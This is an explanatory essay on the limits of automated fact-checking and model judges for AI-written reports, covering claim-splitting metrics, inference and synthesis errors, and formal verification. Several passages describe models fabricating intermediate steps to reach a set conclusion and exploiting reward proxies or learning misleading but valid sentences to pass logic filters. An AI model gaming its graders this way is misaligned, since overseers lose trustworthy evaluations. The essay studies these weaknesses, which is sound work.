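# Claims that resist external checking: inference, synthesis, omission and forecasts

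## What execution, retrieval and citations can check

Language models write research summaries, policy advice and a lot of code. Developers need many judgments of how good this work is, both to compare models and to train them. During training, a model produces several answers, a judge grades them, and the training procedure makes answers like the higher-graded ones more likely. The judge may be a person, another model (a model judge), or both.

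A judge who relies on impressions is easy to mislead, so developers give judges external checks, which test an output against something outside it. The judge can run the code, retrieve documents that bear on a claim, or open the cited source. These checks catch invented references, wrong dates and programs that crash. The remainder is whatever makes an output good or bad that external checks cannot settle at the time of grading. For example, a report may state only true things and still draw a bad conclusion from them, rely on weak sources, omit what the reader most needed to know, or predict wrongly.

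### A judge with tools

Even a single sentence can be hard to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid online raters used ordinary web research to verify 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. The raters agreed with high-quality reference labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a model the team had trained for the same job. The model splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, reasons about them, and rates each claim and then the sentence. The team sampled it 50 times per sentence, took the most common rating, and used the share of valid samples that agreed with that rating as a measure of confidence.

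On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, a majority vote of the raters was still more accurate than the model (71.3% versus 60.5%). Having people judge only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they could see the search results and quotations the model had found. When they also saw the model's verdict and confidence, they relied too much on the model.

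Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a model judge that picks the better of two responses. The judge first answers set questions about the responses, such as whether running code would help. It then uses whichever of its three tools fit: a web fact-checker, a code interpreter that can write and run its own tests, and a version of the interpreter that checks mathematics. Finally, it uses the results to pick a winner. On pairs of long factual answers, where one answer had planted errors, the tools raised the accuracy of a simple GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81%. A judge with a more elaborate prompt improved only from 78% to 80%.

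When no tool fits, this system uses the plain judge, with no outside evidence. Even when a tool runs, it checks only facts or code, and the model judges everything else unaided.

A judge has to open a cited source to check whether it supports the claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined biographies from the search-assisted PerplexityAI and found citations on 36.0% of the sentences with good factual support and 37.6% of the sentences without it, so the presence of a citation did not indicate whether a sentence was well supported.

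### From a text to a score

For long texts, most automatic checking follows a recipe of splitting and verifying, which Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, still describe as the dominant approach. In its full form it has five steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, statements that carry one piece of information each.
2. Discard the claims that look uncheckable.
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim that is left, from Wikipedia or a web search.
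4. Give each claim a verdict, supported or unsupported.
5. Average the verdicts.

FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues introduced, made this recipe standard, though without the second step. For a single text the formula is

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

and a model's score is the average over the texts it produced, leaving out the prompts it declined to answer. The team asked three systems for biographies. Human annotators corrected a model's split of each text into claims, and others checked every claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 a biography. ChatGPT, in its 2023 form, scored 58.3%. An automated version then replaced the annotators with retrieval and a second model that judges each claim true or false.

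Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim must be beyond debate, every claim must matter equally, and the source must not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions reasonably well. Policy advice fits all three poorly, most obviously the second, because a wrong street name and a wrong casualty figure would lower the score equally. The formula also gives no credit for coverage. In the paper's example, a short biography of Mary I of England is almost entirely accurate but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession.

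*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) filters out statements that can't be checked. Song, Kim and Iyyer objected that earlier methods treat every statement as checkable, so a response loses marks for a metaphor or a piece of advice. They prompt the model that extracts claims to leave out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions. How much is left depends heavily on the kind of writing. Each remaining claim is then used as a Google query, and a model reads up to ten result snippets. The model may call the claim supported only if the evidence supports every part of it.

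The last step is more elaborate than an average. Write S for the number of supported claims and C for the number extracted. Then

precision P = S ÷ C
recall R = S ÷ K, capped at 1
F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

where K is the median number of claims that the compared models produce on that kind of task. The recall term stops a model from scoring well with two safe sentences. It is purely a count, though: a response reaches full recall with any K supported claims, whatever they are about.

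*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which handles only the splitting and filtering, but does them more carefully. Its Selection stage identifies sentences with verifiable content and rewrites mixed ones to keep only that content. Disambiguation sets aside sentences whose ambiguity the context cannot resolve. Decomposition splits the remaining sentences into claims that make sense alone.

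In the published examples of Selection, the model removes one whole sentence predicting that a medical technique "could revolutionize transplantation" and another recommending public transport. In a sentence on Islamic calligraphy, it keeps the statement that styles varied by time and region but cuts the clause about what the variety reflects. The study's guidelines for human annotators similarly classify "This implies that John Smith is a courageous person" as interpretation. They also say a sentence that only summarizes the ones before it usually contains no verifiable claim.

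Excluding such claims is sensible in fact-checking, since a search engine should not be used to decide whether someone is courageous. But readers of an advisory text act on its forecasts, recommendations and conclusions, and a score that leaves these out covers only the supporting material.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose the link between them. Song and colleagues discuss the sentence that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether the first solidified the second. Keeping the sentence whole preserves the link, but checks on long claims of that kind tend to be inconclusive because the link doesn't appear in any snippet.

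### From a score to a reward

A developer who can compute a score can train on it. In reinforcement learning the model produces an answer, receives a number (the reward) and shifts towards answers that earn more. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five methods for training models to be more factual, three of which score claims extracted from long answers. One of the three, FLAME, uses the FActScore ratio to rank pairs of answers, and the model learns to prefer the higher one. Another, FactGRPO, uses the reward

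r = S ÷ (1 + T) + a·log(1 + S) + b·(relevance grade)

where T is the number of claims, S the number supported, a and b are weights, and a model judge supplies the relevance grade. The first term rewards precision, with a slight tilt towards length: 9 supported claims out of 10 earn 0.82, and 18 out of 20 earn 0.86. Other designs pay all or nothing on the result of a retrieval check, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses one reward of each type as a baseline.

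In each case the grade is a proxy for the quality of the answer, and training exploits whatever the proxy doesn't measure, such as relevance. Min's human annotators could label a fact irrelevant, which counted against the text. But according to Amatya and colleagues, FActScore, VeriScore and a related metric called SAFE all credit a supported claim even if it is irrelevant to the question. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

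### How accurate the checkers are

Precision is the share of the items a checker picks that are correct, and recall is the share of all the correct items that it picks. FActScore measures precision, with the model's claims as the items. Metropolitansky and Larson tested how well different methods identify the sentences in a text that contain a factual claim. VeriScore had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 67.8%, so nearly every sentence it picked contained a factual claim, but it missed about a third of the sentences that did. Claimify had a precision of 93.2% and a recall of 93.9%.

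The false-alarm rate is the share of items without the target property that the checker picks anyway. In the same test, it was about 2% for VeriScore, 12% for Claimify and over 90% for SAFE, which extracts claims from nearly everything.

Some checkers score how suspicious an item is instead of giving a yes or no. For these, researchers report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

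Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. For example, two judges who each pass 90% of texts at random will agree 82% of the time but have a kappa of 0. In VeriScore, two authors compared the output of two claim extractors on 169 examples and made the same choice on 106, which is 63% agreement and a kappa of 0.43.

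Checkers still pass many unsupported factual claims. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes as supported. On a benchmark with human labels, the rate was 42% for Claude Opus 4.8 without search and between 36% and 66% for earlier pipelines with search. The paper's own checker, which groups related claims and reuses evidence, had a rate of 36% with about three searches per text, while the earlier pipelines needed between 16 and 107. A text with a perfect score may therefore still contain factual errors. The discussion below assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

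### A memo that scores 100%

The following example is invented, including every number in it. A town council asks a model whether to build a flood barrier, and the model writes a memo in favour. The memo cites real reports and describes them accurately. It says that the barrier would cost $12 million. It says that in a neighbouring town yearly flood damage fell from $700,000 to $300,000 after a barrier went up, a saving of $400,000. A short program attached to the memo divides the cost by the saving and prints 30 years. Five things ought to worry the council:

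1. The memo credits the neighbouring barrier with the fall in damage, which in fact came from a dry decade.
2. It counts three reports as three findings, although all three analyse the same dataset.
3. It leaves out a hospital downstream, where the barrier would raise the risk of flooding.
4. It ranks the protection of property above evacuation time.
5. It predicts that the barrier will pay for itself in 30 years.

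Suppose the procedure splits the memo into 23 claims. The filter removes three: a remark that the neighbour's experience shows what a barrier can do, the advice to put property first, and the payback forecast. The checker finds good evidence for each of the remaining 20. The neighbouring barrier exists, damage there fell by the stated amount, and each of the three reports contains what the memo attributes to it. The score is 20 out of 20, or 100%, and F1@K is also 100% if K is 20 or below. The program runs, and 12,000,000 divided by 400,000 is 30. Every citation links to a real document that contains the cited statement.

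If the memo had said flatly that the barrier caused the fall, VeriScore would probably have kept the sentence, found nothing decisive and marked it unsupported. FActScore, which has no filter, would have kept all 23 claims, and if the three extra ones failed, the score would have been 20 out of 23, or 87%. But a memo with a sound causal argument, a defensible ranking and a careful forecast would lose the same three claims, because no web page supports those either. Memos would score lower for containing judgements, whether or not the judgements were sound.

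### Why the checks miss

The checks miss the five faults for different reasons, and a bigger budget would help with only some of them.

The procedure starts from the memo's sentences, so it can miss what the memo leaves out. It misses the hospital because no sentence mentions one. It also misses the dataset shared by the three reports. The memo lists the reports without mentioning the shared dataset, so readers may assume the reports are independent, but the memo never says so and a checker has no false statement to find. To catch either omission, a judge needs information from outside the memo, such as a map of the river or a list of what a flood assessment should cover.

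Other checks are possible but take too much work. To find out whether the neighbour's damage fell because of the barrier or the weather, somebody would need rainfall and river records, and preferably figures from similar towns without barriers. That is a small research project, far beyond ten search snippets. Preparation can make a check easier. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of a competition maths problem, which is trivial to mark with the answer key, and code that comes with ample test cases, but advice to one particular town has no answer key. A little more effort doesn't reliably help either. Song and colleagues manually rechecked 15 claims that annotators had marked inconclusive. Reading the full web page settled one, further searching weakly contradicted another, and 13 stayed open.

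A future observation will show whether the payback forecast was right, but the council votes this year and the training run ends even sooner. Until that observation is available, a judge can examine the reasoning behind the forecast by going back to the dry decade, the source of the calculation's $400,000 figure.

Some questions have no agreed standard. Two engineers could accept every fact about the river and still disagree about whether an extra hour to evacuate is worth more than keeping a street of houses dry, and further searching would not settle it. People who build and test checkers mostly avoid such cases. FActScore's first assumption rules them out, and Findeis and colleagues tested mainly on pairs where experts agree which response is better. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) found that professional fact-checkers use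 different house scales even for ordinary verdicts, with no agreed mapping between them. One of these scales ends in the rating "uncheckable". Readers who see that rating know that a question remains open, but they can't learn this from a grade if a filter discarded the claim before scoring.

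## Wrong conclusions drawn from true facts

The flood memo attributed a fall in damage to the neighbouring town's barrier, but the fall came from a dry decade. This is an inference error, a conclusion that does not follow from the true facts given for it. The error also affected the payback forecast. If the barrier accounted for only half of the fall, the payback time would be 60 years instead of 30.

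Checking claims one by one can't catch a wrong conclusion that readers draw from true claims. A score such as FActScore depends only on which atomic claims a text contains, so two texts that split into the same claims get the same score, even if they order the claims differently and lead readers to different conclusions.

### How an inference can fail

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors that models make when they write proofs for logic puzzles. Two of its categories also apply to ordinary prose. One is invalid deduction, in which the conclusion does not follow from the premises the writer cites. For example, a writer might say that damage fell in every town that built a barrier and that damage fell in a particular town, then conclude that this town built a barrier. Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because damage can fall for other reasons.

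An insufficient premise is relevant but incomplete. The flood memo applies the neighbour's saving to the council's town, which works only if the two towns have similar rivers and similar property at risk. The writer can repair this by adding the missing premise, which a checker can then look up, whereas an invalid deduction needs a different argument.

Wu and colleagues also found that many failures were "result-oriented". The models had a set conclusion to reach and made up intermediate statements to get there. A model is in much the same position when a council asks it to make the case for a barrier.

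A causal claim inferred from a sequence of events also leaves out a premise, that nothing else changed at the time. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes a check that labels the relation between two events as cause, enable, intend, prevent or none, in both the claim and the evidence, and then compares the labels. If the memo attributes the fall to the barrier and a river survey attributes it to the drought, the comparison could expose the conflict. But it works only if someone has already published an answer to the causal question.

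A text can lead readers to a wrong conclusion without stating it. Suppose the memo had said only that the barrier opened and that damage fell by more than half over the next ten years. Most readers would assume the barrier was the cause, but a checker would have no causal claim to test. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example of a man who "had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her". Readers assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If he had already decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both halves are true.

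### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie to measure how often checkers miss this kind of error. Each of its 1,303 items starts from a television transcript or literary text, about 4,200 words long on average, and an accurate summary of it. GPT-4o-mini split the summary into events in the order they happened, then retold them in a different order as one smooth story, so that the causes seemed to change.

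Every summary has four false versions, with four degrees of disorder. The measure counts inversions, which are pairs of events that come in the wrong order. With n events there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

disorder = inversions ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

which is 0 for the true order and 1 for a complete reversal. Take an invented town with this history:

1. A run of dry years begins.
2. Flood damage falls.
3. The council approves a barrier.
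4. The barrier opens.

If the story is told in the order 1, 3, 4, 2, event 2 comes after events 3 and 4 instead of before them. Two of the six possible pairs are then inverted, which gives a disorder of 0.33. All four events happened, but this order makes the barrier seem to have reduced the damage. The least disordered versions are the hardest to detect, because most of the story is still in its true order.

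Two annotators reviewed 200 of the false versions. Depending on the level, they found that the meaning had changed in 96% to 100% of them and that the core events were intact in 98% to 100%.

Each checker scored the true and false summaries. The table gives the AUC in percent, so 50 is no better than chance. All three checkers in the table ran on GPT-4o-mini. DoveScore is the team's own method.

| Version | Disorder | FActScore | Judge reading the whole text | DoveScore |
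|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 50.85 | 68.77 | 69.06 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 51.06 | 66.39 | 68.27 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 50.24 | 63.17 | 65.80 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 49.65 | 58.57 | 57.87 |
| Average | | 50.45 | 64.23 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance, as one would expect from its formula. Three methods that check sentence by sentence did slightly better, averaging between 51.62 and 56.63. The whole-text judge in the table did best of the existing methods.

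DoveScore splits a text into event facts, which have a place in time, and descriptive facts, which don't. It checks each fact against the source. Then it puts the correct events in order twice, once as the source has them and once as the text has them, and computes the disorder between the two lists. The formula is

DoveScore = α × E × (1 − disorder) + (1 − α) × D

where α is the share of facts that are events, E is the share of event facts that are correct, and D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct. If 80% of the facts are events and every fact is correct, a disorder of 0.33 brings the score down to about 0.73. A disorder of 0.10 brings it down only to 0.92, and a true summary could easily score that low if the model made a few mistakes in sorting. That probably explains the poor result on the extreme versions.

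DoveScore, which checks event order, raised the average by 14.8 points over FActScore, but by only one point over asking the same model to read the whole text. So DoveScore mostly recovers information that splitting the text removes.

The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama models with up to 70 billion, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Within the Qwen3 family, the average rose from 50.90 for the smallest model to 63.49 for the largest, so a current frontier model might judge whole texts much better. A stronger model would not fix FActScore, though, unless the claims it extracts also include the order of events.

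*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6-Luna, on how pairs of events in a narrative relate in time. They did best on common relations such as "before" and "after", where a DeepSeek model had F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.56. They almost never recognised that two events partly overlapped (F1 of 0.07 or less for every model). The DeepSeek model's answers were nearly free of contradictions, yet 24.7% of them were wrong. Checking a timeline for contradictions would therefore miss many errors.

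### Models as the misled readers

A model that searches the web and writes a report can, like any reader, draw wrong conclusions from true facts. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models sets of truthful social-media posts about real news events. Each set suggested a rumour that no post established. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. One model read posts about a siege in a Sydney café that included a count of 13 people, and concluded that there were 13 hostages.

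Review by more models helped less than one might hope. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five runs of a model voted, and when a judge model reread the posts along with the five reports. The runs had all read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence. The same problem arises when weighing several sources.

Hu and colleagues then built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the conclusion. When the models received its assessment, the accuracy of their decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The monitor works best on simple claims, such as a number or a person's identity. It has an obvious drawback for research, where good conclusions often depend on combining several documents, none of which is enough alone.

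### Long chains of reasoning

Small error rates compound when each conclusion depends on the one before. If an argument has 20 steps and each independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. A score that averages over the steps would still be near 97%. For a 90% chance that the whole argument holds, each step would need to be right about 99.5% of the time.

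*Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 systems on 102 research questions that require long chains of reasoning. A typical question rests on about 12 intermediate conclusions, and the team mapped which of these depend on which. They sorted the conclusions into thirds by depth in the map and counted how often a system's response failed to state them correctly. The failure rate was 48.8% in the first third, 55.3% in the middle and 69.3% in the last.

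This pattern could arise because errors accumulate or because deeper conclusions tend to be harder. Guo and colleagues warn that their result does not show that early failures cause later ones.

Their figures also show that the assumption of independence can be far off. GPT-5.5, the most accurate system they tested, stated 73.6% of the intermediate conclusions correctly. If its errors had been independent, it would have got 12 out of 12 on only about 2.5% of questions, but it gave the right answer and every intermediate conclusion on 34.3%. Its mistakes clustered in certain questions, so the 54% above is an illustration and shouldn't serve as an estimate for any real report.

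A better score for chains of reasoning would withhold credit from a conclusion when something it depends on is wrong or missing. Guo and colleagues compute such a score. GPT-5.5 drops only from 73.6% to 70.3%, but Llama 4 Maverick drops from 46.7% to 37.8%, which means that many of its correct statements depended on something wrong or missing. Computing the score requires a map of which statements depend on which. Guo and colleagues prepared one for every question, but ordinary reports don't include one.

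*Composition Collapse* (2026) concludes that models with stable knowledge of individual facts may still be unable to reason with them in combination. It tests this with 79 facts about historical events, such as the year of the first powered flight, and questions that combine 2 to 11 of them.

Breaking an argument into steps can help a judge check it, provided each step keeps its premises. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often make errors in their proofs that they reject when given the same inference on its own. Splitting an argument into atomic claims doesn't allow this kind of check, because it removes the premises.

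### Handing the inference to a machine

A program can check the inferences in some arguments. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and a proof in Lean, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the Lean proof checker accepted it, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. A mathematician who doesn't trust the model or can't follow its argument can still be confident that the formal theorem follows from the formal definitions.

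Reasoning in ordinary language must be translated before a theorem prover can check it. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MATP, a tool in which a model translates the premises and each reasoning step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". The prover then adds the step's negation to the premises and searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, the step follows from the premises. If the premises instead contradict the step itself, the tool marks the step false. Otherwise, it marks the step unknown.

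In the MATP paper's opening example, GPT-3.5-Turbo reaches the right answer even though two of its steps bring in unsupported information and another contradicts the premises. Checking only the final answer would have missed these errors. Across 10,830 pieces of reasoning by ten models, MATP scored more than 42 points higher at verifying steps than judges that rely on prompting alone.

Wu and colleagues report a similar advantage. Their checker, which also pairs a translating model with a prover, agreed with human experts on 98.8% of steps. Model judges agreed with the experts on 77% to 87%, even though they had reference solutions. Both results come from puzzles that state every premise in a few plain sentences, which makes them much easier to check than a policy memo.

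Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, apply a solver to real documents. Companies in the United States attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their filings, giving each figure a label, a period and a unit. When a model answers a numerical question, VeriFin looks up the tagged figures it needs. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, never from the answer. For Apple's total operating expenses in 2025, in millions of dollars, the solver receives

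a = 34,550 (research and development)
b = 27,601 (selling, general and administrative)
|a + b − answer| ≤ 0.5

The correct total is 62,151, and the tolerance allows for rounding. VeriFin accepts an answer that satisfies all the constraints, rejects one that can't, and abstains if it fails to establish a figure or formula.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 92 wrong answers on Hall and colleagues' set of 600 questions. VeriFin accepted none of them, while competing methods accepted between 6 and all 92. However, VeriFin also rejected 46 correct answers. The set left out questions that call only for qualitative interpretation, so the result doesn't cover judgments about whether a company is well run or its shares are a good purchase.

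### What the formal check leaves open

A solver or proof checker guarantees only that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises. Someone still has to establish that the formal statement means what the author intended. Kekatos and colleagues point out that when a translation error goes unnoticed, the system issues a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

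This mistake is easy to make in Lean. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. In a theorem about flood savings that used natural numbers, a rise in damage from $300,000 to $700,000 would count as a saving of zero instead of a loss of $400,000. The proof could be flawless even though the theorem wasn't the one its author intended. For the Hirsch result, mathematicians have to confirm that the Lean definitions of a polyhedron, a path and a polynomial bound match the usual ones. That normally takes far less reading than the proof, and then they only have to judge whether the result matters.

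Everyday language is harder to translate. Zheng, Li and colleagues traced most of MATP's failures to the translation stage, which was over 99% accurate on two sets of simple sentences but less accurate on a third with more natural wording. MATP redid the translation whenever its verdict differed from the puzzle's known correct verdict, which a judge of new work would not have. It also deletes steps containing words such as "possible", and such words are common in careful advice.

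VeriFin's wrongful rejections had similar causes. In one case the solver worked correctly, but VeriFin checked a correct figure for 2025 against data for 2026.

Training can improve translation into formulas when the subject is narrow enough. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, train small models to translate the rules in corporate loan agreements into formulas. A solver computes the reward from the numerical thresholds in the rules. The resulting checks caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the errors in other models' analyses. The method suits loan rules because they include the values needed to test the formulas, which most policy arguments do not.

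The premises may also be false. VeriFin takes the filed figures as given, so it would approve a correct sum of fraudulent numbers. The flood memo's payback argument could pass a solver too, but its author would have to state that the barrier caused the saving and that the saving will continue. Both premises were easy to overlook in the original memo, and a reader could question them once they were written down.

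### Sound arguments that mislead

Chan and colleagues object that even with a perfect translation and true premises, people draw conclusions that don't logically follow. Suppose a tariff on French goods is certain to rise by 10%. The sentence "The tariff will rise if interest rates do not fall" is then logically correct, since the tariff will rise in any case. A logic-based checker would approve it, but most readers would wrongly conclude that lower interest rates would prevent the rise.

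Chan and colleagues argue that a model under pressure to get past a logic-based filter could learn to produce sentences like that, even if few writers do. Their example of the fight and the break-up seems more worrying, since any report that tells events in sequence can lead readers to supply the causes. Chan and colleagues also doubt that showing people the formal derivation would help, because many readers could not review it (and readers often fail to notice missing steps even in plain prose).

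They propose having a language model list the conclusions that people would probably draw from a claim, then checking those against the evidence too. The more of these conclusions lack support, the lower the claim's score. They have not tested this, and they concede that the model might invent inferences no reader would make. They also argue against training such a model to follow strict logic, because that would remove the human habits of inference it is supposed to predict.

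Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on formal methods, though they think it has less force for arithmetic. A figure of 62,151 for a company's operating expenses is either right or wrong. For the sentence about damage falling after the barrier opened, the proposal would at least produce the claim that the barrier caused the fall, but someone would still need the weather records to find out that it didn't.

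## Combining many sources into one account

The flood memo's three reports all analyse the same dataset, so they give the council less evidence than they seem to. The error is in the memo's synthesis, the work of combining several sources into one account. The writer has to decide which sources are independent, which deserve more weight, how to handle conflicts between them, and how far a result applies beyond the place where it was measured.

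A valid citation shows that a document contains a statement, but a judge who opens the document learns nothing about other documents that copied the statement or contradict it. The way models search makes this worse. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that retrieval by similarity favours papers that mention the same things as the claim. For the claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y, it returns papers about X and Y whether they demonstrate the effect, refute it or study something else. If the writer cites a paper that demonstrates the effect, the citation is sound, and the judge has no reason to look for papers that refute it.

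Sources can also seem to conflict when they don't. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) gives an example from research on AI and jobs. The McKinsey Global Institute projected in 2024 that generative AI could automate up to 30% of work hours by 2030. A later study of about 25,000 Danish workers found no significant change in hours or wages in the first year after chatbots arrived. Both may be right, since they cover different periods and tools. A report that cites only the projection would pass a citation check as easily as one that explains the difference.

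### Counting the same evidence more than once

The cost of treating dependent reports as independent can be worked out for the flood memo. Suppose the council starts with a 10% belief that the barrier would pay off, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each report, taken alone, is three times as likely to favour the barrier if it would pay off as if it would not. One report then multiplies the odds by 3. If the three reports are independent, the odds become

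(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If all three rest on one dataset and add nothing to each other, the odds become

(1 ÷ 9) × 3 = 1/3

or 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The citations are equally valid in both cases.

Real sources often fall somewhere in between. Three teams might analyse the same flood records with different methods, so that their errors overlap only partly. If the errors follow a normal distribution with equal spread, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then k sources are worth

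k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take this formula from earlier work on combining evidence. With ρ = 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5. If they all point equally strongly towards the barrier, they multiply the odds by 3^1.5, or about 5.2, and the probability comes to about 37%. A writer who wants to get this right has to know roughly how much the reports share, and a citation doesn't include that.

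One common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this on cases with an exact right answer. Two sources each gave three reports about a yes-or-no fact, any single report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly one source's reports depended on each other. In the 744 cases where the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. Their answers had been very close to the right probability without the instruction, but were typically off by about 21 percentage points with it because they threw away good evidence. The instruction worsened the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the reports were independent and improved them when the reports were copies.

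How much to discount overlapping sources depends on how much they share, and outside an experiment nobody supplies that number. A judge therefore can't test for double counting by checking whether the model followed a rule against it.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models heavily discount exact repetitions, which are the most obvious case. But the flood memo's three reports have different authors and wording, and share only their data. The paper gives a similar warning about AI agents that share a retrieval corpus or an upstream tool.

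### Findings that grow in the retelling

The neighbouring town's saving came from one river in one decade. The sentence "Barriers cut flood damage by more than half" would have been a claim about rivers in general, but the memo could have cited the same source for it.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden results in this way. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and looked for conclusions of three kinds:

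- a general statement with no limit on whom it covers, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would tie it to the people in the study
- a recommendation, where the study may only have described what happened

Broad conclusions were more common in most models' summaries than in the originals. The gap was between 26 and 73 percentage points for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and at most 20 points for the Claude models. Asking for accuracy didn't help. On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's gap was 45 points when the prompt simply requested a summary and 60 points when it also said to avoid inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in expert-written summaries from a medical journal's digest.

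The study compared claims only with the original text and did not assess whether the broader claims were justified, so some of these changes may be harmless. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better or worse. A split-and-verify checker is poorly suited to detecting such changes, however common they are now. It would search for evidence that parental warmth is protective, find a study in which it was, and mark the claim supported.

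Still, this is one of the easier parts of synthesis to check, because a judge who has both texts can see whether the summary's conclusion covers more people, places or times than the source's does.

### A literature review with a known answer

Someone has to know the whole literature to count what a synthesis misses or misjudges. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses a literature that Schultz already knew, on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had led a published review of the 102 articles that use the term. Four are specifically about the plume, 14 use it as an integral part of their argument, and 84 mention it in passing.

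In July and August 2026 the team gave five AI tools the same prompt to find the articles. Two of them, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's own computer. The team ran these two again after signing in to a university library.

| Tool | Articles found, of 102 | With library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | not tested |
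| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | 7 | not tested |

Before the login, the five tools together found 57 articles. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so the true total may be higher. The tools found 78% of the articles published from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, and none of them named one of the four articles specifically about the plume. A review built on these results would lean towards recent work even if it cited every article correctly.

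Next, the team gave the full set of PDFs to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool had to build a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and a verdict on whether the article discussed the plume substantially. Every quotation from Codex and Claude appeared word for word in its source, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101. All three tools classed the 18 substantial articles correctly. But of the 84 passing mentions, Codex classed 66 as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude 34. Agreement with the published review's classification, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.09 for Codex and NotebookLM and 0.34 for Claude. Checking Codex's quotations against their sources would have found no errors, even though its verdicts agreed with the review only slightly more often than chance would predict.

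The same three tools then each wrote a critical synthesis of the 102 articles under ten set themes. Two experts on storms rated every theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria without knowing which tool had written it. Reviewer A was Schultz, and Reviewer B had played no part in the earlier review. These are the average ratings for accuracy (the study's term is "veracity") and insight:

| Tool | Accuracy, A | Insight, A | Accuracy, B | Insight, B |
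|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

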